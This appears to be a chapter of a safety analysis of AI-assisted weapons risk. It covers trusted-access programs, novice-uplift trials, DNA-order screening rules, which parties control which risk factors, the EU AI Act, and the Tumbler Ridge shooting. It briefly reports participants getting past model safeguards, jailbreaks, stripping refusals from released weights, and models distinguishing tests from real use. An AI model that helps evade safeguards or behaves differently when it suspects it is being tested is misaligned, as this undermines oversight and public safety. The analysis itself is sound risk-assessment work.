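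| Scheme | Who can use it | What access provides | Continuing limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life science special access (OpenAI) | Selected institutions with service agreements | More detailed answers on dual-use subjects | OpenAI still blocks help with weapons and monitors for abuse |
| GPT-Rosalind (Axios) | Selected enterprise customers | A model for life sciences research | Customers need a legitimate purpose and strong security and governance |
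| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Vetted life sciences professionals | Claude Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to professional research | All other safeguards remain |
| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Vetted security professionals, in three tiers | Fewer blocks on security work | Anthropic retains data by default and can narrow or withdraw access |

A builder also needs to know whether its approval extends to its customers. Under Anthropic's cyber terms, an approved company may use the model on its own code and systems, but needs separate approval to serve customers. It can apply to offer a managed service, in which its staff run the model and customers receive finished work, such as a report, without entering prompts or seeing the model's raw output.

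As of October 2026, Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications for products that customers use themselves. It divides these products into constrained ones, whose users can neither direct the model nor see its raw output, and unconstrained ones, which are all the others. If the same rules applied to chemistry, the study assistant would be unconstrained, because students write their own questions and read the model's replies. Its builder could be approved for its own research without being allowed to offer students the same access. Without such a rule, one approved account could give thousands of unvetted people a model with fewer safeguards, which would make A-1 much more likely.

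Some schemes approve the people who build applications. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes access for vetted partners developing new biodefence applications. These partners have a defensive purpose and probably a narrow group of users, so the model developer has fewer assumptions to check than for an open study app.

Vetting also creates a risk of L-2 for people a developer finds hard to verify. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a user complains of blanket refusals for academics outside selected institutions and mentions scientists in Brazil. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but other schemes have also restricted access narrowly. In September 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, though it was working with the US government to include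 more partners in the US and abroad.

A university could reduce this loss by running its own version of the study assistant. It already knows its students and their courses, so it could vet the students more easily than the model developer could. The developer would have to let the university pass on its access to them, and the university would have to keep records and respond to misuse.

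## The hazard in the wider society

Instructions for a weapon injure nobody until someone acts on them. The person who has them still needs materials, equipment, skill and time, and other people may notice the plan or limit the damage. The widest boundary includes everyone who affects these later steps: users, suppliers, police, regulators and health services. Three hazards describe this system:

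- **T-1:** a person who intends an attack has both working instructions and the materials, and nobody able to intervene knows [L-1].
- **T-2:** suppliers fill dangerous orders without screening them [L-1].
- **T-3:** health services cannot detect or treat the result in time [L-1].

None of these entries mentions AI. The instructions in T-1 would be just as dangerous coming from a chatbot, a textbook or a former colleague. T-2 and T-3 would belong on the list even if nobody had built a language model. S-3, the blocking of legitimate work, also stays on the list, and suppliers can add to that loss by turning away honest customers.

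### One condition among several

T-1 requires several things at once. Let *i* be the chance that a would-be attacker obtains working instructions and can follow them, *m* the chance that the attacker obtains the materials, and *d* the chance that someone notices and can step in. If the three are independent, the share of would-be attackers who reach T-1 is:

*i × m × (1 − d)*

AI mainly raises *i*. If it multiplies *i* by a factor *u*, other parties can restore the earlier level of risk by reducing *m × (1 − d)* by a fraction of 1 − 1/*u*. For example, they can offset a doubling of *i* by halving the chance of obtaining the materials, or a quadrupling by cutting that chance by three-quarters.

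This probably understates the work needed, because AI may affect the other terms too. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) points out that advances in generative AI now bear on nearly every step of developing a biological weapon, including acquiring materials.

The last part of T-1, that nobody able to intervene knows, is hard to prevent because the evidence is scattered. An AI company may see worrying questions and a supplier may see a worrying order, but neither sees both. An investigator who could compare the questions and purchases of the scientists whom Anthropic blocked in September 2026 would have had a better chance of learning what they were trying to do. Such comparisons need a legal basis and limits, because they would also expose the work of many honest researchers.

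### From help to ability

Experiments are needed to estimate how much AI raises *i*. Two controlled studies from February 2026 compared novices with and without AI, one on written and computer tasks and the other in a laboratory.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of problems, including virology troubleshooting and work with biological software. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long task under one of the two conditions. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

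Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this comparison may overstate the novices' advantage. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

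The laboratory results were much weaker. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory to work out for themselves how to do five tasks, which together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells.

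The main test was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

| | Written and computer tasks | Laboratory tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
| Participants | 57 novices | 153 novices |
| Comparison group | Internet without AI | Internet without AI |
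| Models | Mainly o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Claude Opus 4 added midway | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, o3, o4-mini and others, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added late |
| Main result | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The laboratory result leaves open whether AI made a difference. The interval allows for anything from a three-quarters cut in the success rate to an increase of more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

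Other measures in the same trial favoured AI. In the AI group, 69% grew cells to the required standard, against 55% of the internet group. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main test.

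The trial also suggests why good written answers may not lead to good laboratory work. Novices often can't tell when an answer is wrong. Models frequently gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells.

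The two studies therefore measured different parts of *i*. Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could find good answers, and Hong and colleagues tested whether they could carry out the work. Neither study measured *m*. The laboratory trial supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and it tested the steps separately rather than as a whole project. Five people succeeded with the internet alone, so removing AI would not have reduced *i* to zero.

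### Why results from older models do not set a limit

Both studies tested models from 2025. The laboratory trial ended that August, and participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. Anthropic later judged that a much newer model, the one behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, could meaningfully help someone make a known weapon, though this judgement does not come from a comparable trial.

A finding that AI helped is more likely to hold for later models than a finding that it did not. If novices gained from o3, they would probably gain at least as much from a more capable model with similar safeguards. But if they gained little because the model confused DNA sequences, they could gain more from a model that makes fewer such errors. Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology tools, released since their trial, that reduce these errors.

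Uplift can also grow without a better model. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices could have gained more by using the same models better. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph may be the easiest way for a beginner to ask what has gone wrong. People may get better at using models with practice, and companies may build products that make models easier to use or connect them to automated equipment.

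The estimate of 1.4 is also an average across participants, while T-1 requires only one capable and determined person. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Their trial is useful as a baseline, and a developer could repeat it with current models, but the time this takes is a problem. The trial took eight weeks and the results appeared six months later, whereas Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November.

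### Rules for screening DNA orders

Some controls exist only at this boundary. Of these, biosecurity specialists have given most attention to screening orders for synthetic DNA. Laboratories routinely buy custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. Suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and check who the customer is. According to Mehta and Hopkins, researchers consider this the key point for intercepting misuse, because it is where a sequence on a computer becomes physical material.

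Screening of DNA orders began as a voluntary practice. In 2006, a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequately checking the buyer or the order, which showed how easily a dangerous order could get through. By 2024, the major suppliers commonly screened orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently.

The United States issued a new policy on synthetic DNA and RNA on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy these materials from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for eight years.

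The policy also applies to benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. A new machine must not run any job that an approved screening tool has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Under the previous framework, suppliers largely vouched for themselves. Now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening tools, and the health department will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

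Britain relies on voluntary guidance from October 2024. Under it, suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order and have customers update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026) records a minister confirming to Parliament in February 2026 that the guidance was voluntary. By August, ministers were considering legislation, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

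The European Commission proposed a broader screening duty in its Biotech Act of December 2025. It would apply to every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU. Ministers agreed on a companion directive in June 2026, as Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) reported, but the screening duty is in a separate regulation. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* reports that the proposal would also create an advisory group to monitor biological risks, including those from AI models.

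| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Condition of federal funding | Voluntary guidance | Proposed law |
| Scope | Federally funded buyers and the suppliers they use | All suppliers and users | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU |
| Penalty | Loss of funding and up to five years' exclusion from it | None | Up to 5% of annual global revenue |
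| Timing | Full force in October 2027 | In place since October 2024 | Adoption expected in 2027 |

As of early December 2026, none of the three has a general rule in force that requires every supplier to screen. An analyst should therefore treat T-2 as a possible state of the present market.

Even when it takes full effect, the American policy will not cover privately funded buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about a quarter of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. A supplier that also sells to federally funded laboratories may screen everyone, but one that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Two bipartisan bills in Congress, which NTI wants legislators to combine, could close this gap.

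Rules elsewhere have even more gaps. New Zealand's bill has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. China has no national screening policy, though some of its largest suppliers, including BGI, attest that they meet an industry standard. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* observes that the scrutiny an order receives can depend more on the supplier and country the buyer chooses than on how dangerous the order is.

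American rules may nevertheless influence suppliers abroad. American buyers make roughly 30–40% of synthetic DNA purchases, and Mehta and Hopkins think rules for selling to them could plausibly reduce risk from about half of global orders. A reduction that large would require rules covering the whole American market, so the current policy should have a smaller effect.

### How well screening works

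AI can make screening software less effective, because design tools can produce proteins that differ in sequence from known dangerous ones but may work in a similar way. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four screening tools on AI-redesigned sequences broken into short pieces. Developers had recently updated all four to handle AI designs better. Two reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades.

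These results are encouraging, since 50 nucleotides is also the threshold in the new American policy. But the test covered only the software. A supplier also has to run it on every order, investigate what it flags and recognise customers who use false identities. Horvitz, who works at Microsoft, still considers it urgent to develop methods that depend less on comparing sequences.

One such method that involves AI developers directly is SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind prototype that watermarks AI-designed proteins without degrading their function. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents it as a way to give DNA suppliers more confidence about what they ship. SynthID Bio can identify only designs from tools that apply the watermark, and someone with a copy of an open model might use a version that does not.

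Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that also helped pay for the laboratory trial, has set screening targets for 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants to keep DNA cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy, and to prevent attackers from finding out which suppliers are lax.

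A rough calculation shows why that secrecy matters. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen orders, those that do catch 90% of dangerous ones, and an attacker chooses suppliers at random. A dangerous order would then get through 28% of the time. If a rejection had no consequences, an attacker who tried three suppliers would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. If the first rejection led to an investigation, the attacker might never place a second order. An attacker who knew which suppliers did not screen could avoid this risk by ordering only from them.

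The value of screening therefore depends heavily on what happens after a supplier flags an order. Under the new American policy, approved screening tools report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. This also helps to prevent T-1, because someone who can intervene then knows about the order.

Several American specialists welcome the policy but doubt that it is enough. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, summarises their comments to the journal *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the length threshold still leaves room for evasion. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules for benchtop machines cover only new ones, though many older ones are still in use, and that people can modify DNA without ordering it. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress, but says NIST has a lot to do quickly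 and may not receive the money to do it.

### Controls on chemicals and preparation for an outbreak

For chemical attacks, the control comparable to DNA screening is on precursors, the ingredients from which someone could make a toxic chemical. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists toxic chemicals and precursors in three schedules, and its member states must declare and restrict various activities involving them. Many of these substances also have ordinary industrial uses, so authorities can't ban them all.

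Export controls restrict some transfers of chemical and biological materials. Mehta and Hopkins note that the biological controls have traditionally relied on lists of named organisms and sequences. Suppliers can apply these lists easily, but the lists can miss new organisms and sequences. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) describes controls on DNA synthesis and exports as the main regulatory safeguards against making harmful biological agents from scratch. It warns that authorities lack the enforcement capacity to keep up as the technical barriers fall.

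T-3 concerns what happens when prevention fails. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) has separate chapters on prevention, detection, attribution, response and resilience, and uses the COVID-19 pandemic to examine where disease monitoring failed. It treats attribution, which means working out who carried out an attack, as a deterrent, since people may be less willing to attack if they expect investigators to identify them.

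Early detection helps most with an infectious disease, because preventing one infection also prevents those it would have caused. If cases double every five days, for example, detecting the outbreak ten days earlier would let the response begin with a quarter as many cases. But a chemical attack may injure people within minutes, so health services depend on antidotes, protective equipment and trained staff that are already in place.

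Gronvall considers DNA screening only one measure among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. Both would also help against a natural pandemic, so they are easier to justify than a measure whose value depends entirely on how likely an attack is.

### Avoid, defend and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) sorts measures against AI harm by when they act. Avoidance makes dangerous use less likely even though the AI capability is already widespread. Defence blocks or reduces the first harm after someone has used the capability dangerously. Remedies limit the damage that follows. The paper applies this scheme to election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control over AI, but the scheme also fits weapons.

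| Stage | Example for a weapon | Hazard it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Suppliers screen orders, and police investigate the ones they flag | T-1 and T-2 |
| Defend | People at risk already have vaccines or protective equipment | T-3 |
| Remedy | Hospitals treat the injured, and health services stop further spread | T-3 |

Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why society needs adaptation measures as well as controls on AI itself. Controls on capability can fail, they restrict beneficial uses along with harmful ones, and they become less practical as smaller groups learn to train advanced models. Bernardi and colleagues expect some adaptation to happen by default, but think that adapting enough will require planning and considerable investment.

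Bengio and colleagues likewise discuss societal resilience as part of risk management, alongside technical safeguards. They also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society vulnerable. The uplift studies are an example, since their results are uncertain and soon out of date. The dilemma is less of a problem for resilience measures because many are worthwhile even if uplift turns out to be small.

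### The case for the widest boundary

A supplier's checks work regardless of where the instructions came from. An attacker may use a stolen model, an open-weight model without refusals or no AI at all, but still has to obtain the materials. This is a considerable advantage over filters and account monitoring, which protect only the service that runs them. The checks also matter because tests could miss a dangerous capability before release. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

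Screening may also be good value. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. They say free screening software has greatly reduced the cost of compliance, and that a universal rule would stop careless suppliers from undercutting careful ones. Major American DNA suppliers have endorsed legislation for the whole market. Life scientists, technologists and security experts also called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026).

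The £3.50 figure supports screening, but it doesn't show that screening is cheaper than controls on AI, because it includes no comparison with filters or refusal training. Any such estimate also depends on how often attackers would try and how much harm they would cause, and both are very uncertain.

The argument about L-2 is more persuasive. A supplier can ask a laboratory to establish its identity and purpose, then serve it with little delay. Fable 5's original biology filter, by contrast, also affected people who didn't intend to order DNA. If checks on materials are reliable, developers may be able to answer more biology questions without raising the risk of an attack.

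### The case against it

No single organisation designed or runs this system. For DNA screening in the United States alone, NIST tests the tools, the health and agriculture departments deal with the supplier list, the FBI may receive reports, and Congress would have to extend the rules to private buyers. An analyst can list T-1, but perhaps nobody has the authority to divide up the work of preventing it.

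These institutions are also slow compared with AI development. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new screening policy within 90 days. The White House published the policy 15 months after that deadline, and it won't take full effect for almost another year. By contrast, Anthropic expected in 2025 that it could often repair its filters within ten days of discovering a new jailbreak. A future administration could also revise the screening policy, and NIST's work depends on funding.

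Another objection is that advances in AI could weaken several layers of protection at once, whereas people who recommend such layers often assume that one can hold when another fails. Better laboratory advice may arrive in the same period as design tools that make screening harder. Multiplying *i* by *m* as if they were independent would then underestimate the risk. Horvitz's results suggest that screening tools can keep up if somebody continues to update them.

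In the formula for T-1, refusals and filters reduce *i*, screening reduces *m*, and reporting raises *d*. The formula gives no reason to choose only one term, but AI developers can use the widest boundary as an excuse to leave the work to suppliers. Until the rules on materials apply to everyone and authorities enforce them, reducing *i* is one of the few things that can be done quickly.

A developer that relies on suppliers should state exactly what it assumes, as the maker of a car part would. It should specify which suppliers screen orders, which customers the screening covers, what happens to a flagged order and who checks, because "suppliers screen orders" is too vague. Once the new policy takes full effect in October 2027, a developer could use it to support this assumption for federally funded laboratories in the United States. For privately funded buyers, the developer would still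 need evidence that the particular supplier screens orders.

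## Which party controls which state

Putting a state inside the system boundary does not give anyone power over it. The widest boundary includes capability, safeguards and materials, but no single party can change all three. An analyst can check which of the five variables from the earlier example each party can change.

A party *sets* a state if its own decision is normally enough to determine the value. It *influences* a state if it can only make a value more or less likely, and *observes* a state if it can learn the value but not change it. Each cell in the tables below gives the strongest of these that applies, or "none".

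### Control over a hosted model

Suppose a developer keeps the weights on its own servers and rents the model to the company that makes the chemistry study assistant.

| Party | Capability | Custody of weights | Safeguards | Access | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Sets | Sets | Sets | Influences | None |
| Application builder | Observes | None | Influences | Sets | None |
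| User | Observes | None | Influences | Influences | Influences |
| Suppliers of materials | None | None | None | None | Sets |
| Authorities | Influences | Influences | Influences | Influences | Influences |

The developer controls capability only partly, since it cannot choose exactly how much virology a model learns. The developer can vet or suspend the builder's account, but the builder decides which students may register. The builder can test the model and add its own instructions and checks, but it cannot change the weights.

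The user influences three states but sets none of them. A user can try jailbreaks, give a false identity or place an order for materials, but whether each attempt works depends on another party's controls. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on lessons from industrial disasters, criticizes many approaches to AI safety for pushing responsibility onto front-line developers and end users. For a hosted model, making end users responsible would mean relying on the party with the least control.

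Authorities influence every state through rules, inspections and penalties, but other parties have to make the changes. This influence varies widely. A government that requires suppliers to screen orders has a direct effect on materials, while one that only tests new models has little effect on capability.

One firm can fill two rows. For ChatGPT, OpenAI sets every state except materials.

### After the weights are released

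If the developer publishes the weights, ten of the 25 cells change. The table shows them in bold.

| Party | Capability | Custody of weights | Safeguards | Access | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | **Influences** | **None** | **Influences** | **None** | None |
| Application builder | **Sets, in its product** | None | **Sets, in its product** | Sets, in its product | None |
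| User | **Sets, in a private copy** | None | **Sets, in a private copy** | **Sets, in a private copy** | Influences |
| Suppliers of materials | None | None | None | None | Sets |
| Authorities | Influences | **None** | Influences | Influences | Influences |

Once others run their own copies of the weights, the developer no longer controls any of the states. Its earlier data filtering and refusal training still influence the copies, but it has no accounts to suspend, so it can no longer influence who has access.

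The builder gains control over its own product. For example, a laboratory that develops antidotes could run a copy of the model without the filters that block toxicology questions, which would reduce L-2.

A user with a private copy of the model gains the most control, because they can retrain it, remove its safeguards and share it with anyone, including novices who could not have altered it themselves.

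Authorities can still regulate companies that build products on the weights, but a person with a copy at home is much harder to regulate. No one can recall the copies, so custody becomes a state that no party controls.

In the five-variable example, once the weights are public, a loss requires only high capability and obtainable materials. Nobody can lower the capability of the public copies, but suppliers still control whether materials are obtainable. They are therefore the only party left that controls a state on which the loss depends.

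### Boundaries nest, but control does not

Each of the four boundaries contains the one before it. If control worked the same way, the application builder would set everything the model developer sets, and access as well. For the hosted model, the developer does set everything inside the first two boundaries, but the builder and the suppliers each set only the state that their own boundary adds:

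| Boundary | States it adds | Who sets them |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Capability, custody | Model developer |
| Model with its safeguards | Safeguards | Model developer |
| Deployed application | Access | Application builder |
| Wider society | Materials | Suppliers |

In symbols, let *B*₁ to *B*₄ be the sets of states inside the four boundaries, and let *C* be the set of states that a party sets. Then:

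*B*₁ ⊂ *B*₂ ⊂ *B*₃ ⊂ *B*₄

*C*(developer) = {capability, custody, safeguards}, *C*(builder) = {access}, *C*(suppliers) = {materials}

The three *C* sets do not overlap. Together they cover everything inside the widest boundary, but nobody holds them all.

The builder can still prevent hazards that involve states it does not set. Hazard A-1, in which help reaches an unvetted user, requires a capable model, safeguards that fail and an unvetted user. Vetting every user removes the last condition, whatever the developer does. A party prevents L-1 if it breaks one condition on each route to that loss.

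Avoiding L-2, by contrast, requires every check to let a researcher's legitimate project through. Suppose a project must pass three independent checks, by the developer, the builder and a supplier. If each check misses 20% of dangerous projects, only 0.8% get past all three. But if each wrongly stops 5% of legitimate projects, about 14% fail at least one check. These figures are invented, and real checks are unlikely to be independent, but the example shows why adding parties tends to reduce L-1 and increase L-2, unless the parties share what they know about honest users.

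The developer and the builder can also each have information the other lacks. The developer can change the filters but may not know who is typing. The builder knows the student but can't see why a filter blocked a question. Leveson holds that every controller, human or automatic, acts on a model of the process it controls, and that this model goes wrong when feedback is missing. She cites the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The cockpit displays left out waypoints behind the aircraft, which contributed to the crew not realising that they had already passed the one they were looking for. A developer that sees 50,000 students as one account similarly lacks feedback about individual students, so it may respond sensibly to everything it can see and still miss the one who needs attention.

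### States that nobody sets

Leveson draws on Leplat's studies of industrial accidents, which found problems where the responsibilities of two controllers meet. At an iron and steel plant, accidents were frequent at the boundary between the blast furnace and transport departments. A signal that showed transport workers the state of the furnace stopped working and stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to repair it.

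The loss of a Milstar satellite involved a similar gap. The launch vehicle used incorrect data from a software load tape. Investigators found that nobody had tested the software with the actual tape, because each group involved in testing assumed another group was doing it.

The study assistant could easily have such a gap. The developer might assume that the builder reviews alerts about individual students, while the builder assumes that the developer's account monitoring would catch anything serious. Both assumptions are reasonable, and both companies may be doing everything in their contract, yet neither would be responsible for making sure someone reads the alerts.

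Faverge, whom Leveson also cites, suggested that these problems grow with the number of management levels between the workers and their nearest common manager. The two departments at the steel plant had a common manager at some level. A model developer and an application builder are separate companies, so the nearest equivalent may be a regulator or a court, which usually gets involved only after something has gone wrong. The two companies therefore need to agree in advance on who reads the alerts.

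### States that two parties set in conflict

Problems also arise when two controllers act on the same thing. Leplat cited a study of the steel industry that found that 67% of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas where activities overlapped, although such areas were only a small percentage of the total.

Leveson's best-known example is the 2002 collision of two aircraft near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller and the onboard collision avoidance device (TCAS) gave conflicting instructions. One pilot followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. By Leveson's account, the aircraft would have missed each other if both pilots had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. Her list of TCAS hazards includes interference with a controller's advisory.

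Most conflicts over an AI model's safeguards are milder, because each party can usually only add refusals. If a laboratory instructs the model to answer its toxicologists and the developer's filter blocks the answer, the stricter party prevails. The toxicologists lose time (L-2), but nobody gets dangerous help.

The conflict becomes dangerous when two parties try to prevent the same attack in incompatible ways. Suppose police are investigating a user and want the account left open so they can see what the user asks next. The developer's policy is to ban such users immediately. Either plan might work alone, but if the developer bans the account while the police are relying on it, the user can move to another service where neither can see the conversations. At Überlingen, a rule about whose instruction took priority would have prevented the collision if both crews had known and followed it.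 Police and developers could agree on a similar rule in advance.

### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives legal duties to several of these parties. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, finds that the division of duties reflects four principles, including control and foreseeability. A model's developer controls its design and can foresee some general dangers, such as the model making chemical weapons easier to design. An organisation that uses a product controls who operates it and for what purpose.

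The Act calls the developer of a general-purpose model its *provider*. A company that builds the model into a product is the provider of an AI system, or a "downstream provider". A *deployer* is a person or organisation that uses the system professionally, such as a hospital that uses a diagnostic tool.

| Role in the Act | What it must tell others | Other duties | Application date |
|---|---|---|---|
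| Provider of a general-purpose model | How the model works and its limits, for companies that build on it | Document design and testing | August 2025 for new models |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Instructions for use, including limits and human oversight, for deployers | Manage risks and have the system assessed | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Information for people whom the system affects | Follow the instructions, keep logs for at least six months, and stop using a system that poses a risk | December 2027 or August 2028 |

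A 2026 amendment introduced the later dates, as *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) explains. Of the duties in the table, only the model provider's apply today. Even after 2028, few duties may apply to the study assistant, because a product that only answers students' questions is probably not high-risk. The Act's high-risk uses in education are mainly decisions about students, such as admission and grading.

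The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider of such a model must also assess and reduce that risk and report incidents.

Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider, with documentation duties that cover only the changes. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold of more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Someone who removes the refusals from a published model would almost never meet it, because this takes little further training. The threshold is a reasonable way to spare small companies paperwork, but compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the hazard.

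The Act relaxes some duties for providers that publish their models' weights, except for models with systemic risk. Teichmann reasons that the provider has given up direct control, so the burden moves to whoever deploys the model. This matches the second control table but leaves out the provider's control over the decision to publish. W-2, the release of dangerous weights, occurs at publication.

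This scheme largely leaves out two of the five parties. A student who uses the study assistant at home isn't a deployer, because the term covers only professional use. Suppliers of laboratory materials come under other laws, such as the proposed Biotech Act, which includes a screening duty.

The duties to inform others also mostly require the model's developer to inform the people who use the model. But preventing an attack often depends on information from a user's conversation reaching someone who can intervene.

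### The warning signs before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Six of the victims died at the local secondary school and two at the shooter's home. The case shows what can happen when one party sees the warning signs but another has the power to act.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy gave the company's account in a letter to Canadian ministers (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025, an automated system flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account. Human reviewers examined it, and OpenAI banned it for breaking the company's rules. The reviewers also considered telling the police, but did not find "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. After police named the shooter, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account.

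The police had other information. According to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), officers had visited the home several times over concerns about the shooter's mental health and had taken her for assessment. They had also seized guns from the home and returned them after a successful court petition. CTV News' *Here's what we know about the Tumbler Ridge shooter* reported that authorities last had contact with her in 2025.

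| | OpenAI | Police |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about gun violence | Reviewed them in June 2025 | Heard from OpenAI only after the attack |
| Mental health | Had only what she told the chatbot | Knew from repeated visits |
| Guns at the home | No sign that it knew | Had once seized some |
| Power to act | Could ban the account | Could seize guns without a warrant, given reasonable grounds |

Accounts of the decision inside OpenAI differ. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen employees discussed the conversations and some urged senior managers to contact the police. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) retells the same report as if the employees themselves had decided against contacting the police. British Columbia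 alleges in a lawsuit that the company's leaders rejected a recommendation to refer the case, according to a September report, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). No court has tested that claim.

Whoever made the decision, the threshold was poorly suited to what OpenAI could see. A conversation may reveal violent interests without naming a target or a date. Whether such a threat is credible depends partly on the person's history and access to guns, and the police knew more about both. OpenAI therefore judged credibility with only part of the evidence, and the police never had the chance to combine that evidence with their own.

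In the formula for T-1, *d* is the chance that someone notices a would-be attacker and can step in. This case suggests splitting it into three:

*d = n × r × a*

Here *n* is the chance that a company notices the warning signs, *r* the chance that it then reports them, and *a* the chance that the authorities act effectively on the report. If, to use invented figures, *n* is 80%, *r* is 10% and *a* is 50%, then *d* is 4%. Perfect detection would raise *d* to 5%, while reporting half of the cases it noticed would raise *d* to 20%. At Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI noticed but did not report, so better detection in June 2025 would not have helped.

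More reporting would expose the private conversations of more harmless people. If one flagged user in a thousand would ever attack anyone, police would receive about a thousand reports for each real attacker. O'Leary's letter mentions privacy as a reason for caution. Setting the filter threshold involves the same kind of trade-off, but a mistaken report can bring police to someone's door.

It is also uncertain whether a report would have prevented the attack. British Columbia alleges in its lawsuit that one telephone call could have prevented it. But the police already knew that the shooter was troubled, and they say they had never seized the two main guns they believe she used. They did not know where the gun used at the school had come from. A report might have given officers grounds to search the home again, but it is unknown whether they would have found that gun.

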